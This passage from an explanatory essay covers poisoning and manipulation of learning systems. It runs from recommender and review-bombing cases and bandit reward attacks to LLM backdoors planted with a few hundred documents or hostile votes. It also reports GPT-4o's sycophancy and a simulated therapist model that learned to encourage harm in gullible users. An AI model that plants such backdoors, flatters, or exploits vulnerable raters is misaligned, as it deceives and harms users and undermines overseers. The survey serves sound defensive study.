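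If a recommender uses a language model to read product descriptions, a seller may not need fake accounts. The seller can hide instructions in a product's description, as in the kitchenware shop example, or try to plant a preference in an assistant's memory. If the operator also trains the model on customers' clicks, the clicks gained by a successful trick could poison the training data.

### A prank on Amazon

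In December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the Christian broadcaster Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for men under the heading "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items". Amazon generated this list automatically from what visitors viewed and bought, according to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which reposts a report from the technology site CNET.

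Amazon removed the link that Friday. A spokeswoman said the company had investigated and found that the results were "not that of hundreds of customers going to the same items". She didn't say how many people were responsible or what they had done. Van Roy and Yan describe the incident as manipulation of Amazon's collaborative filtering, perhaps without a commercial motive. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* blames "hackers", but a few people could have produced the same result by repeatedly opening the two pages, without breaking into anything.

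If that is what happened, Amazon's system learned a false connection between the two books from some visitors' behaviour and showed it to everyone else. Publicity could then have strengthened the connection, because curious people who clicked on the recommendation would have added real joint visits to the fake ones.

The pranksters later moved on to the page's "So you'd like to…" recommendations, which customers wrote themselves. The site displayed what people typed without learning from it, much as Tay did when users told it to repeat after them. Not every strange suggestion on the page was a prank. Christianity Today notes that Amazon itself was telling visitors that "Customers who wear clothes" also shop for clean underwear and cheetah-print slippers.

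### One-star campaigns

The 2017 campaign against CNN's app did not rely on machine learning. CNN had identified the man who made a video of President Trump wrestling a figure representing the network, and many people saw a threat in its statement about withholding his name. On 5 July, a 4chan user started a thread called "Operation: Mobile Assault" that asked people to give the app one star. Within nine hours, the app had more than 2,000 one-star reviews, according to Digiday's *CNN’s mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters*.

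App stores averaged these ratings, so how far the score fell depended on how many older ratings the average included. Wyrich, in *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews*, reported on the Friday that the reviews had hit the current version hardest on Apple's store, while the Android app still averaged 3.8. Apple's page separated the current version's reviews from those of earlier versions, so the current version, like a new item, had few older ratings in its average. If an app had 30,000 ratings averaging 4.0, 2,000 one-star ratings would lower its average only to 3.8. Digiday reported a score of one star in both stores, possibly because it was writing several days later.

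CNN released a routine update to its app on 10 July, and the App Store reset the app's rating count. Like a rollback, the reset removed everything the campaign had added. It also left the app with no ratings to offset a second wave. More than 95% of the new version's reviews gave it one star.

Users who coordinate reviews can also misjudge how an app store ranks apps. In 2020, TikTok users gave Trump's campaign app more than 103,000 one-star reviews, lowering its rating to 1.2. But they had to download the app to review it, and Fortune's *TikTok teens target the Trump campaign again* (2020) reported that the downloads pushed it up the store's rankings. Apple reset the star rating that August, according to Business Insider's *TikTok users review-bombed Trump's campaign app* (2020).

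### Making influence expensive

Sites can require people to buy a product before they rate it. This works better against sabotage than against self-promotion. Suppose a kettle costs $40 and the shop keeps 15% of each sale. A maker who buys ten of his own kettles to post ten verified reviews loses about $60 plus postage. To post ten bad reviews of a rival's $40 kettle, he has to spend $400, most of which goes to the rival.

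Operators can also give new or anonymous users less influence. Yang, Gong and Cai found that eBay strongly favoured visits from registered users, but they got around this by registering ten accounts by hand. They also suggest limiting how many joint visits each account can contribute to any pair of items. With a limit of one, the 23 fake visits in the earlier example would take 23 accounts instead of one. Gmail's caps on each user's reports work the same way.

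Showing less information makes attacks harder to plan. In simulations, Yang, Gong and Cai replaced exact view counts with ranges 2,000 wide, which made the attacks about 40% less effective. For new items, Lam and Riedl suggest starting with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers, so that the first fake account doesn't set the score.

Bursztein warns against punishing whoever benefits from fake ratings. He has seen attackers buy fake likes for other people's legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished.

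Resnick and Sami propose a rule, called the Influence Limiter, that gives users more influence over predictions if their past ratings have improved them. Suppose the system is predicting how much Anna will like a film. When another user rates the film, the system records how far that rating moves the prediction. If Anna later rates the film, the system can check whether the change brought the prediction closer to her real opinion. The rule ensures that the harm a user's next rating could do is never more than the good their earlier ratings have done, plus a small starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept from all of them.

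With n = 1,000 and c = 10, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. In the best case, each of an honest user's ratings does as much good as the limit allows and doubles the user's allowance, which passes 1 after seven ratings. To withstand a million fake accounts, the operator would have to start everyone at 0.00001, and the same user would need 17 ratings. Protection against a thousand times as many accounts therefore requires only ten more ratings from this user. Resnick and Sami prove that any scheme with the same guarantee must sometimes discard a similar amount of honest information, because it takes many ratings to tell a knowledgeable newcomer from someone guessing at random. They also prove that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, so the operator still has to make accounts hard to create.

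An attacker can also earn influence by rating fifty films honestly, and then lie about the one he was paid to promote. Resnick and Sami answer that he can do only about as much harm as the good he has already done, so the attack is a poor way to damage the system. But a seller doesn't care about the system's total error. He might willingly improve the predictions for fifty cheap products in exchange for one false recommendation of an expensive one.

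The scheme also measures only a rating's immediate effect. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could use a rating to mislead later predictions, and that this is easier in a recommender than in a market, because many sites use well-known formulas whose behaviour the attacker can work out in advance. The harm from a false low rating on a good film may never be measured, since Anna might not see the film and rate it. Her own rating isn't fully independent of the prediction either. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction they were shown, even when it was wrong. If a fake account raises a prediction and Anna's rating follows it, the system could credit the attacker with being right.

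### Ratings without a right answer

Gmail could let its users define spam because most people agree on what it is, but people disagree about films and news channels without anyone being mistaken. Many of the CNN reviewers may have sincerely believed that the app deserved one star. Google told Digiday that it was working with CNN to identify spammy reviews, but that accusing an app of spreading "fake news" didn't break its rules. Checking that each reviewer was a real person wouldn't have settled whether the store should count ratings requested on a forum.

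For the same reason, an operator can't easily build a fixed test set of correct ratings, but he can look for suspicious patterns. *The Economist on collaborative filtering* (2005) gives the example of dozens of accounts, all created on the same day, that praise both a bestseller and the same new book. It also describes a proposal by a researcher named Miller to score raters for honesty and correct their ratings accordingly. The proposal depended on assumptions about how people's recommendations are distributed. Real people might not fit those assumptions, so a sincere user with unusual tastes could look dishonest.

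The Influence Limiter avoids the problem by treating Anna's own opinion as the right answer for her. That works less well for a single public score. Resnick and Sami allow the target to be a whole group that receives the same recommendations, but during a campaign like the one against CNN, most of the later ratings would come from other campaigners and would make the earlier ones look accurate.

An agent that chooses suppliers for a company could check some reviews against its own records, but not others. If reviewers say that a supplier delivers on time, the agent can compare that with the delivery dates of its own orders and adjust how much it trusts those reviewers. It has no similar record for checking claims that a design studio does beautiful work, so ten fake accounts could decide which studio it hires.

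## How little hostile input is enough

Ten hostile inputs can do a lot of damage or almost none, depending on how a system combines them with honest ones. Suppose 1,000 honest users each send the number 0 and ten attackers each send 100. The mean rises to 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. The median, the middle value when the inputs are sorted, stays at 0. If the system lowers every input above 1 to 1 before averaging, the mean is 10/1,010, or about 0.01.

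The median does so well here partly because the honest users all agree. If their inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 100, ten attackers who send 100 would move both the mean and the median by about 0.5. A median stops attackers from gaining by exaggerating, but each attacker still counts as one person, and they control the result once they outnumber the honest users.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes relied on exaggeration, so a better update rule could have prevented much of the damage. But there may be a share of hostile data that no rule can withstand.

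### The limit for any learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that there is. They studied programs that learn from labelled examples to sort things into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most of the examples are honest, but an adversary supplies a certain share of them and can choose anything he likes. He knows the right answers and can see the current state of the program. Kearns and Li showed that no program can guarantee an error rate below *e* if the hostile share reaches

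*e* / (1 + *e*)

For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. This limit holds no matter how much data the program has or how long it runs.

Suppose an office's spam filter has to learn which of two newsletters, A and B, is spam. A makes up 5% of the office's legitimate mail, and B makes up 5% of its spam. The attacker supplies copies of B labelled as legitimate and copies of A labelled as spam. Out of 10,000 examples labelled legitimate, 476 are the attacker's copies of B. The other 9,524 are honest, and 5% of them, also 476, are copies of A. The filter therefore sees A and B equally often among the examples labelled legitimate, and the same is true of those labelled spam.

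The filter would receive the same data if B were the legitimate newsletter and the attacker had done the reverse. It can only choose arbitrarily, and if it chooses wrong, it will block 5% of the real mail and let through 5% of the spam. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because even a million would contain the same proportions.

Random mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that some programs can learn accurately even when nearly half the labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. If 30% of all labels were wrong at random, 70% of the copies of A would still have the right one. The attacker does more harm because he can put all his false labels on two newsletters.

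Kearns and Li also showed that a program choosing from a finite set of rules can achieve an error rate of *e* as long as the hostile share of the data is below *e*/4. It does this by picking the rule that disagrees least with a large sample, although finding that rule may take impractically long. So when 1% of the data is hostile, no program can guarantee an error rate below about 1%, but one with enough data and time could guarantee one only slightly above 4%. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail at that share. The comparison is rough, because the theory assumes that one of the available rules sorts the mail perfectly, but the gap suggests that most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes scored words.

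*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes it as well known that, in several models of learning with an adversary, the hostile share of the training data essentially sets a floor on the error rate.

Programs that see only one kind of example are even easier to mislead. Suppose a filter learns only from legitimate mail, and its rules have the form "legitimate if it has these features and lacks those". If the filter considers 21 features, Kearns and Li's result means it can't reliably keep its error below 5% unless hostile examples make up less than 0.25% of its training data. An agent that learns only from work its users approved might have a similar weakness.

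All these figures concern the error rate across everything the system handles. An attacker who targets one subject needs much less hostile input. If newsletter A made up only 10 of every 10,000 legitimate emails, and B were equally rare among the spam, about ten copies of A labeled as spam and ten of B labeled as legitimate would leave the filter no better than chance at classifying either. Its overall error rate would rise by only 0.1%. The attack depends on the attacker's share of the data about the newsletters, and for a rare subject a handful of examples can be half of that data.

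### Steering a system through its rewards

Many systems learn by trial and reward instead of from labelled examples. A news site, for instance, might choose one of several headlines to show each reader and count a click as a reward of 1. It learns nothing about the headlines it didn't show, so it has to divide its time between trying them out and using the best one. Researchers call this a "bandit" problem, after slot machines. One simple method usually shows the headline with the highest average reward so far but occasionally picks one at random, and does so less often over time.

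*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees each choice a system makes and its reward, and can change the reward before the system receives it. An attacker who wants a site to keep showing a poor headline leaves that headline's rewards alone. When the site tries a better headline, he lowers the reward enough to bring that headline's average below the poor one's. The site then chooses the poor headline on its own, and the attacker has to act again only when it experiments with another.

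Those occasions become rare. If the site experiments with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, it does so about ten times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 14 times in the first million. The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards grows just as slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the poor headline's rewards would require a far larger total change, because he would have to alter the reward every time the site showed it.

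Jun and colleagues simulated a system choosing between two options. It chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. They also tested UCB, a common method that adds a bonus to the scores of options it has rarely tried. Over 10 million rounds, UCB chose the worse option all but twice under attack, compared with 156 times without the attack.

Choosing a different learning method may not help. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) reports that Liu and Shroff found an attack that works even when the attacker doesn't know which method the system uses. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), an attacker can steer even methods designed for hostile rewards, and the total amount of tampering needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

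But Jun and colleagues assume a powerful attacker, who sees every choice the algorithm makes before he acts and can lower any single reward without limit. A click is worth either 0 or 1, so someone who suppressed clicks couldn't push an average below zero, and Jun and colleagues say that such cases need a new analysis. An ordinary reader of the news site also couldn't alter other readers' clicks without breaking into the site's data systems.

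Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, studied a weaker attacker, who knows how likely the system is to pick each option but must decide how to change the rewards in each round before seeing which one it picks. Rewards always stay between 0 and 1. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement seems unpopular.

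Standard methods are easy to fool because they rely heavily on early results. A few bad rewards at the start can make a system discard the best option and never try it again. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners side by side and pick one at random in each round. Fast learners are picked most often, so the slow ones are exposed to little of the attack. If the attacker spoils 100 rounds, a learner that handles 1% of rounds will get about one of them. The slow learners take longer to conclude anything, but they can rule out an option that a faster learner still favors.

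With this method, the system's losses grow in proportion to the total corruption, and the operator doesn't need to know the amount in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any method that is nearly optimal without an attacker must sometimes lose this much when there is one. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on their guarantee, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extended the approach to systems that rank lists of items.

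The two results from 2018 are compatible because the attacker has different information in each. Jun's attacker has to interfere only when the site tries a better headline. If he couldn't see the choice, he would have to spoil the better headlines in round after round in case the site picked one, and the total interference would grow with time. This protection depends on the system choosing at random, since an attacker can work out a predictable system's choice in advance.

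### 250 documents among billions of words

Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Even a share that small is a lot of writing, so the assumption suggested that larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

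The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

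The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models trained on the usual amount of text. The models also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

The team found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German. They then tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, using a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success, and increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The team got similar results when they fine-tuned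 GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

This is consistent with Kearns and Li, because a backdoor that appears only after a strange phrase adds almost nothing to the model's error rate on ordinary text. Honest writers never use the phrase, so the attacker supplies all the evidence about what should follow it. The extra data in the fine-tuning tests was harmless requests and answers, none of which showed the right response to the trigger. The experiments therefore show that unrelated data gives little protection, but not how well a few hundred corrective examples that include the trigger would work.

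The figure of 250 has other limits. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to learn, and Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. In a separate test, the backdoors planted in the first stage of training didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards.

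Two studies from 2026 suggest that the amount of poisoned text needed depends on what the attacker wants to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that act as agents. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the backdoor survived later clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. In some runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% would take 40 million tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as Souly's 250 documents contained. The low-rate results come from single training runs and are only a rough guide, but planting a harmful action seems to take much more text than planting gibberish.

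An attacker may be able to alter even 0.1% of a model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training set.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) looked more closely at dilution in fine-tuning, using poisoned examples that taught a model to answer someone called Michael in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones taught this to Qwen3-8B, but 400 didn't. With 500, adding more clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch (the group of examples behind one update) contained less than one poisoned example. But with 1,500, the behaviour reached a rate of between 42% and 62% in every run, even among 400,000 clean examples, and some dilution could strengthen it. So the share of poisoned examples still matters near the minimum number, but dilution gives little protection against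 an attacker who can send a few times more.

### Can one user's votes change a model for everyone?

Someone who poisons training documents can choose every word, whereas a chatbot user can only write prompts and vote on the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether prompts and votes are enough to teach a model something false.

The attacker is a user who prompts the model so that it sometimes states a false claim, and gives a thumbs-up when it does. The operator later trains the model on everyone's votes. The researchers simulated the votes rather than attacking a live service. They trained open models with about 7 billion parameters, usually on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker.

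One of the false claims was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa. Before training, the model chose this claim over the correct answer in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded his prompts. The test questions didn't include those prompts, so the training had also affected the model's answers to other people's questions. The model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

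The team then tried to plant false financial news and varied the amount of honest feedback. With 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with no attack. As in Souly's experiments, the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the hostile votes all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

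The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots normally do. On invented animals and fake news, the model mostly reverted to its answers from before the attack. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. The attack worked better on code, where just 200 hostile examples led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways, so the attack only had to make it produce the insecure version more often.

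The training method also made a large difference. Most of the tests used KTO, which trains a model on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Hillel and colleagues repeated the "wag" attack with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. With DPO, the model gave the false answer in 11% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 65% with KTO, and in 5% of open-ended tests. They call the two methods' results comparable despite this gap.

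One user's votes can change a model for everyone, at least if the operator counts all of them. A company could cap the votes it counts from each account, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services. They confirmed that GPT-5 would state the planted claims when prompted, but not that OpenAI's training would pick them up. Their results also suggest that limits on each user are more useful than they might seem, because an operator can't rely on honest votes to drown out hostile ones but can keep the number of hostile votes too low to work.

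### Which kind of learning does an agent do?

An attacker needs a substantial share of the data when honest data contradict the attack. Someone who wanted to make a model rude to everybody, for example, would have to overcome the effect of every polite exchange in its training data. If the honest data don't cover a subject, a fixed number of examples may be enough, however large the dataset is. None of these studies directly tests the effect of adding contradicting data, but this explanation fits both the newsletter example and the experiments on language models.

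Much of what an agent would learn on the job is uncontested, like the supplier's bank details in the earlier example. For such lessons, the number of hostile examples indicates the risk better than their share of everything the agent reads.

The number of hostile inputs an attacker needs depends on where the agent stores what it learns. If its developer retrains the weights on work from thousands of customers, the experiments suggest that an attacker might need hundreds of examples, or far more for a complicated action. A small office would probably notice 250 strange emails, but they would be easy to miss among millions of tasks. If the agent saves notes, one message could be enough, because it doesn't have to shift an average or survive a training run.

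When an agent learns by trial and reward, an attacker's power depends on whose rewards he controls. An agent that pools ratings from many customers is closer to the setting of Lykouris and colleagues, since no single customer can alter the others' ratings. If an agent adapts to one client, that client sees what it did before deciding how to rate it, much like the attacker in Jun's study. This is no problem if the client is the agent's employer, but it could be if the agent negotiates with a supplier and treats a quick, friendly agreement as success. The supplier could stall whenever the agent asked for a discount and agree at once when it didn't, and the agent would learn to stop asking.

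## Whether a learner can tell good teachers from bad

A supplier can train an agent to stop asking for discounts only if the agent learns from the supplier's reactions. A human buyer would know not to learn bargaining from the supplier. In 2022, researchers at Meta tried to give a public chatbot some ability to judge which users to learn from, and they published enough data for outsiders to see how well it worked.

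### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay as a case of hostile users, but still wanted to learn from the public because paid testers may not talk about what ordinary users care about.

Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the user chose from a menu whether the reply was off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or bad in some other way. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked the user to say in their own words what it could have done better. None of this changed the bot's weights straight away. According to a footnote in the paper, Meta would train the bot in large batches and "the model is not updated online", although the subtitle describes an agent that "continually" learns.

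*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported, three days after the launch, that BlenderBot had repeated stereotypes about Jewish people and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. These remarks probably came from its original training text, from web pages it had searched, or from users who steered it toward them within a single conversation. With batch retraining, three days of chat are very unlikely to have changed its weights. Readers could easily conclude that users had taught it the remarks, however, because a photo caption said that Meta had opened the bot to the public so that it could learn from conversations.

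Meta kept the demo open. Joelle Pineau, who ran its fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" but said that public demos were important for building robust chatbots. According to the launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had by then flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate. That is fewer than 300 messages, but reporters can write a news story about only a few.

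The publicity also seems to have changed who came to talk to the bot. The users Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile than those who came afterward, many of whom wanted to discuss divisive politics, or Facebook and its chief executive.

BlenderBot 3 is obsolete as a product, since ChatGPT came out less than four months later. Meta retrained it on conversations from August to November 2022 and described the result, BlenderBot 3x, in June 2023. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that paid raters judged 94.4% of the new version's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. The replies came from 213 conversations that had been harmless up to that point, so the figures measure ordinary quality more than resistance to trolls. Meta also released 353,000 conversations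 and 155,000 pieces of feedback for other researchers.

The retraining worked because the researchers were selective about what the bot copied. They first tried several methods on a smaller version of BlenderBot and scored the results with an automatic judge. Training it to imitate everything users had written, which is roughly what many people believe Tay did, lowered the share of good replies from 82.9% to 79.0%. The share rose to 90.4% when they instead used the judge to sort the bot's own past replies into good and bad, and trained it to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad.

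### Judging messages and judging people

Meta's researchers also studied how a learner might ignore trolls without being told who they are. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated the problem so that they would know the right answers. They took messages that paid workers had correctly labelled as safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each imaginary user. Half of the users were "helpers", who kept the correct labels. The other half were "trolls", who reversed 80% of theirs in the main test, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers then trained a program on 200 of these messages and tested whether it could recognise unsafe messages in a set with correct labels, where guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

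To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the training messages into several parts. They trained a model on all the parts but one, had it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this until every message had a prediction. They treated a user's label as suspicious if it differed from the prediction. The model making the predictions had learned from trolls as well as helpers, but it was right more often than not.

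The simplest way for an operator to use these disagreements is to delete each message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Another is to count how often each user disagrees and delete everything from users who go over a limit. A third method first removes the worst users, then deletes the suspicious messages from everyone else. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version, which scores each message partly on its own label and partly on the average for the same user's other messages.

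The table shows the error rates after training.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who label disguised abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Judge each message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Judge each user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Judge users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

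Judging users and then messages removed most of the damage done by the trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. Even with perfect knowledge, the error rate would have fallen only to 8%, because deleting the trolls' data leaves fewer examples to learn from.

A user's record helps tell trolls from helpers because it combines several disagreements with the predictions, each of which is weak evidence alone. Suppose the predictions are right 70% of the time. A helper who tells the truth about ten messages will disagree with about three of the predictions. A troll who lies about eight messages and tells the truth about two will disagree with about six (8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.2).

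A troll can get past this check by lying less often. If he lies about only two messages in ten, then by the same arithmetic he will disagree with about 3.8 predictions, which is hard to distinguish from a helper's three. He could save those two lies for the one subject he cares about, like the seller who rates fifty films honestly before lying about one. Ju and colleagues' main tests didn't include trolls this careful. Even with trolls who lied 80% of the time, deleting whole users worked less well than deleting single messages, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. An attacker with many accounts could also send one message from each, so that the operator would have no record to judge.

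All the filters Ju and colleagues tested failed against what they call "gaslight" trolls, who send only disguised abuse, such as an insult without any rude words, and label it safe. The helpers in this test sent ordinary messages, so nobody supplied a correct label for disguised abuse. The model learned from the trolls that such messages were safe, and its predictions then agreed with their labels. The filter that judged each message separately was worse than no filter. It caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it deleted came from helpers.

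### What real trolls' ratings were like

Xu and colleagues used software to flag offensive messages in the released BlenderBot conversations, and called a conversation adversarial if more than 5% of its messages were flagged. They acknowledge that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary, but by this measure about 30% of participants were hostile or testing the bot's limits. Raters judged only 45.5% of the human messages in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 75.4% in the others.

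Yet many of these people rated the bot honestly. Someone can type insults to see what happens and still press thumbs-down when the answer makes no sense. In adversarial conversations, raters approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of the replies that users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. The hostile users' likes were therefore less informative than other people's, but raters still approved of the replies they liked more often than the ones they left unrated.

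Sincere users also gave unreliable feedback. In ordinary conversations, raters saw nothing wrong with 44% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate, or with 54% of those marked as nonsensical.

Xu and colleagues tested how much the automatic judge improved when they filtered out trolls and when they used different ratings. A judge trained on all users' ratings agreed with the raters on 80.7% of test replies. Removing the ratings of users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions, as Ju and colleagues suggest, raised this to 82.0%. Training on the paid raters' labels instead raised it to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels.

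The comparison favours the paid labels because paid raters also decided the right answers in the test, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in taste between raters and users. The choice of judge made less difference to the chatbot itself. When Xu and colleagues trained the small version using a judge trained only on users' ratings, 89.5% of its replies counted as good, compared with 90.4% using a judge also trained on paid labels and existing safety data. The second judge did the scoring, so the true difference might be smaller. Users' ratings were a good guide on average, though unreliable for any particular reply.

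Learning from the judge's verdicts didn't make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small version gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge considered many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it approved may have been unsafe. They solved this by giving the bot examples of changing the subject when a conversation turned abusive, along with counterexamples of doing so when nothing was wrong. Its replies were then safe 99.6% of the time.

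### GPT-4o and the new reward

BlenderBot's users disagreed with the raters in many different ways. In April 2025, OpenAI saw the effects of sincere users who tended to make the same mistake.

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI updated the model every few months by reinforcement learning, using rewards from several sources for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness. That month's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

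According to OpenAI, users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the update as a whole weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward for a reply is its main score plus *w* times its chance of a thumbs-up. A frank reply with a main score of 0.8 and a 60% chance of a thumbs-up gets 0.8 + 0.6*w*. A flattering reply with a main score of 0.7 and a 90% chance gets 0.7 + 0.9*w*. If *w* is above one third, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main score is still higher for the frank one and no user has tried to cause harm.

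OpenAI blames the ratings but calls this an early assessment, and says that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and didn't mention that the reward was new.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of them measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of real users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. These users liked the model, but this was poor evidence that the new reward was sound, because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up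 and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the results from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April, and finished about 24 hours later.

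Methods for finding trolls wouldn't have prevented this and might have made it worse. A check like the one Ju and colleagues tested learns what most users like and looks for people who disagree. If most users enjoy flattery, the check would flag the few who give flattering replies a thumbs-down.

### A small group that rewards harm

GPT-4o's flattery was noticeable because so many people encountered it. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist learned to encourage harmful habits only in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, so its behavior would be much harder to catch.

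The model could tell those users apart because their descriptions made them sound gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the rest sounded independent. If it had been forced to treat everyone alike, good advice would have earned the most approval, but the descriptions let it win approval from both groups. Williams and colleagues then showed the trained model two users who were almost identical except for their character traits, and it treated them differently. They report that other differences between the descriptions have the same effect, even when no one is described as gullible.

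Checking each user might help here. Susceptible users' ratings of a therapist's advice would often differ from predictions based on the other 98% of users, so an operator could protect susceptible users by ignoring their ratings. But a check that also used the users' descriptions might learn to predict the difference and accept the ratings. Williams and colleagues didn't test this kind of filter.

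Even when examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits. It scored better on standard safety tests, though, so an operator who relied on those tests might think the problem had gone away.

The team saw the same kind of change in several versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and found similar results in preliminary tests of another training method. The users in all these experiments were simulated, but Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and others in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. That study supports the general claim that models learn to exploit the people who rate them. Neither it nor the GPT-4o episode, in which the flattery was widespread, shows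 that models would single out a vulnerable minority.

Paid raters have an advantage over users, regardless of skill, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user reveals his tastes and weaknesses in the same conversation that he rates, so the model can learn tricks that exploit them.

### Can a model vet its own lessons?

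Tay apparently had canned answers for a few sensitive subjects and little other protection against abuse. A modern language model can explain why a message is insulting or why an answer is flattery. Perhaps it could read each training example before learning from it and reject the bad ones.

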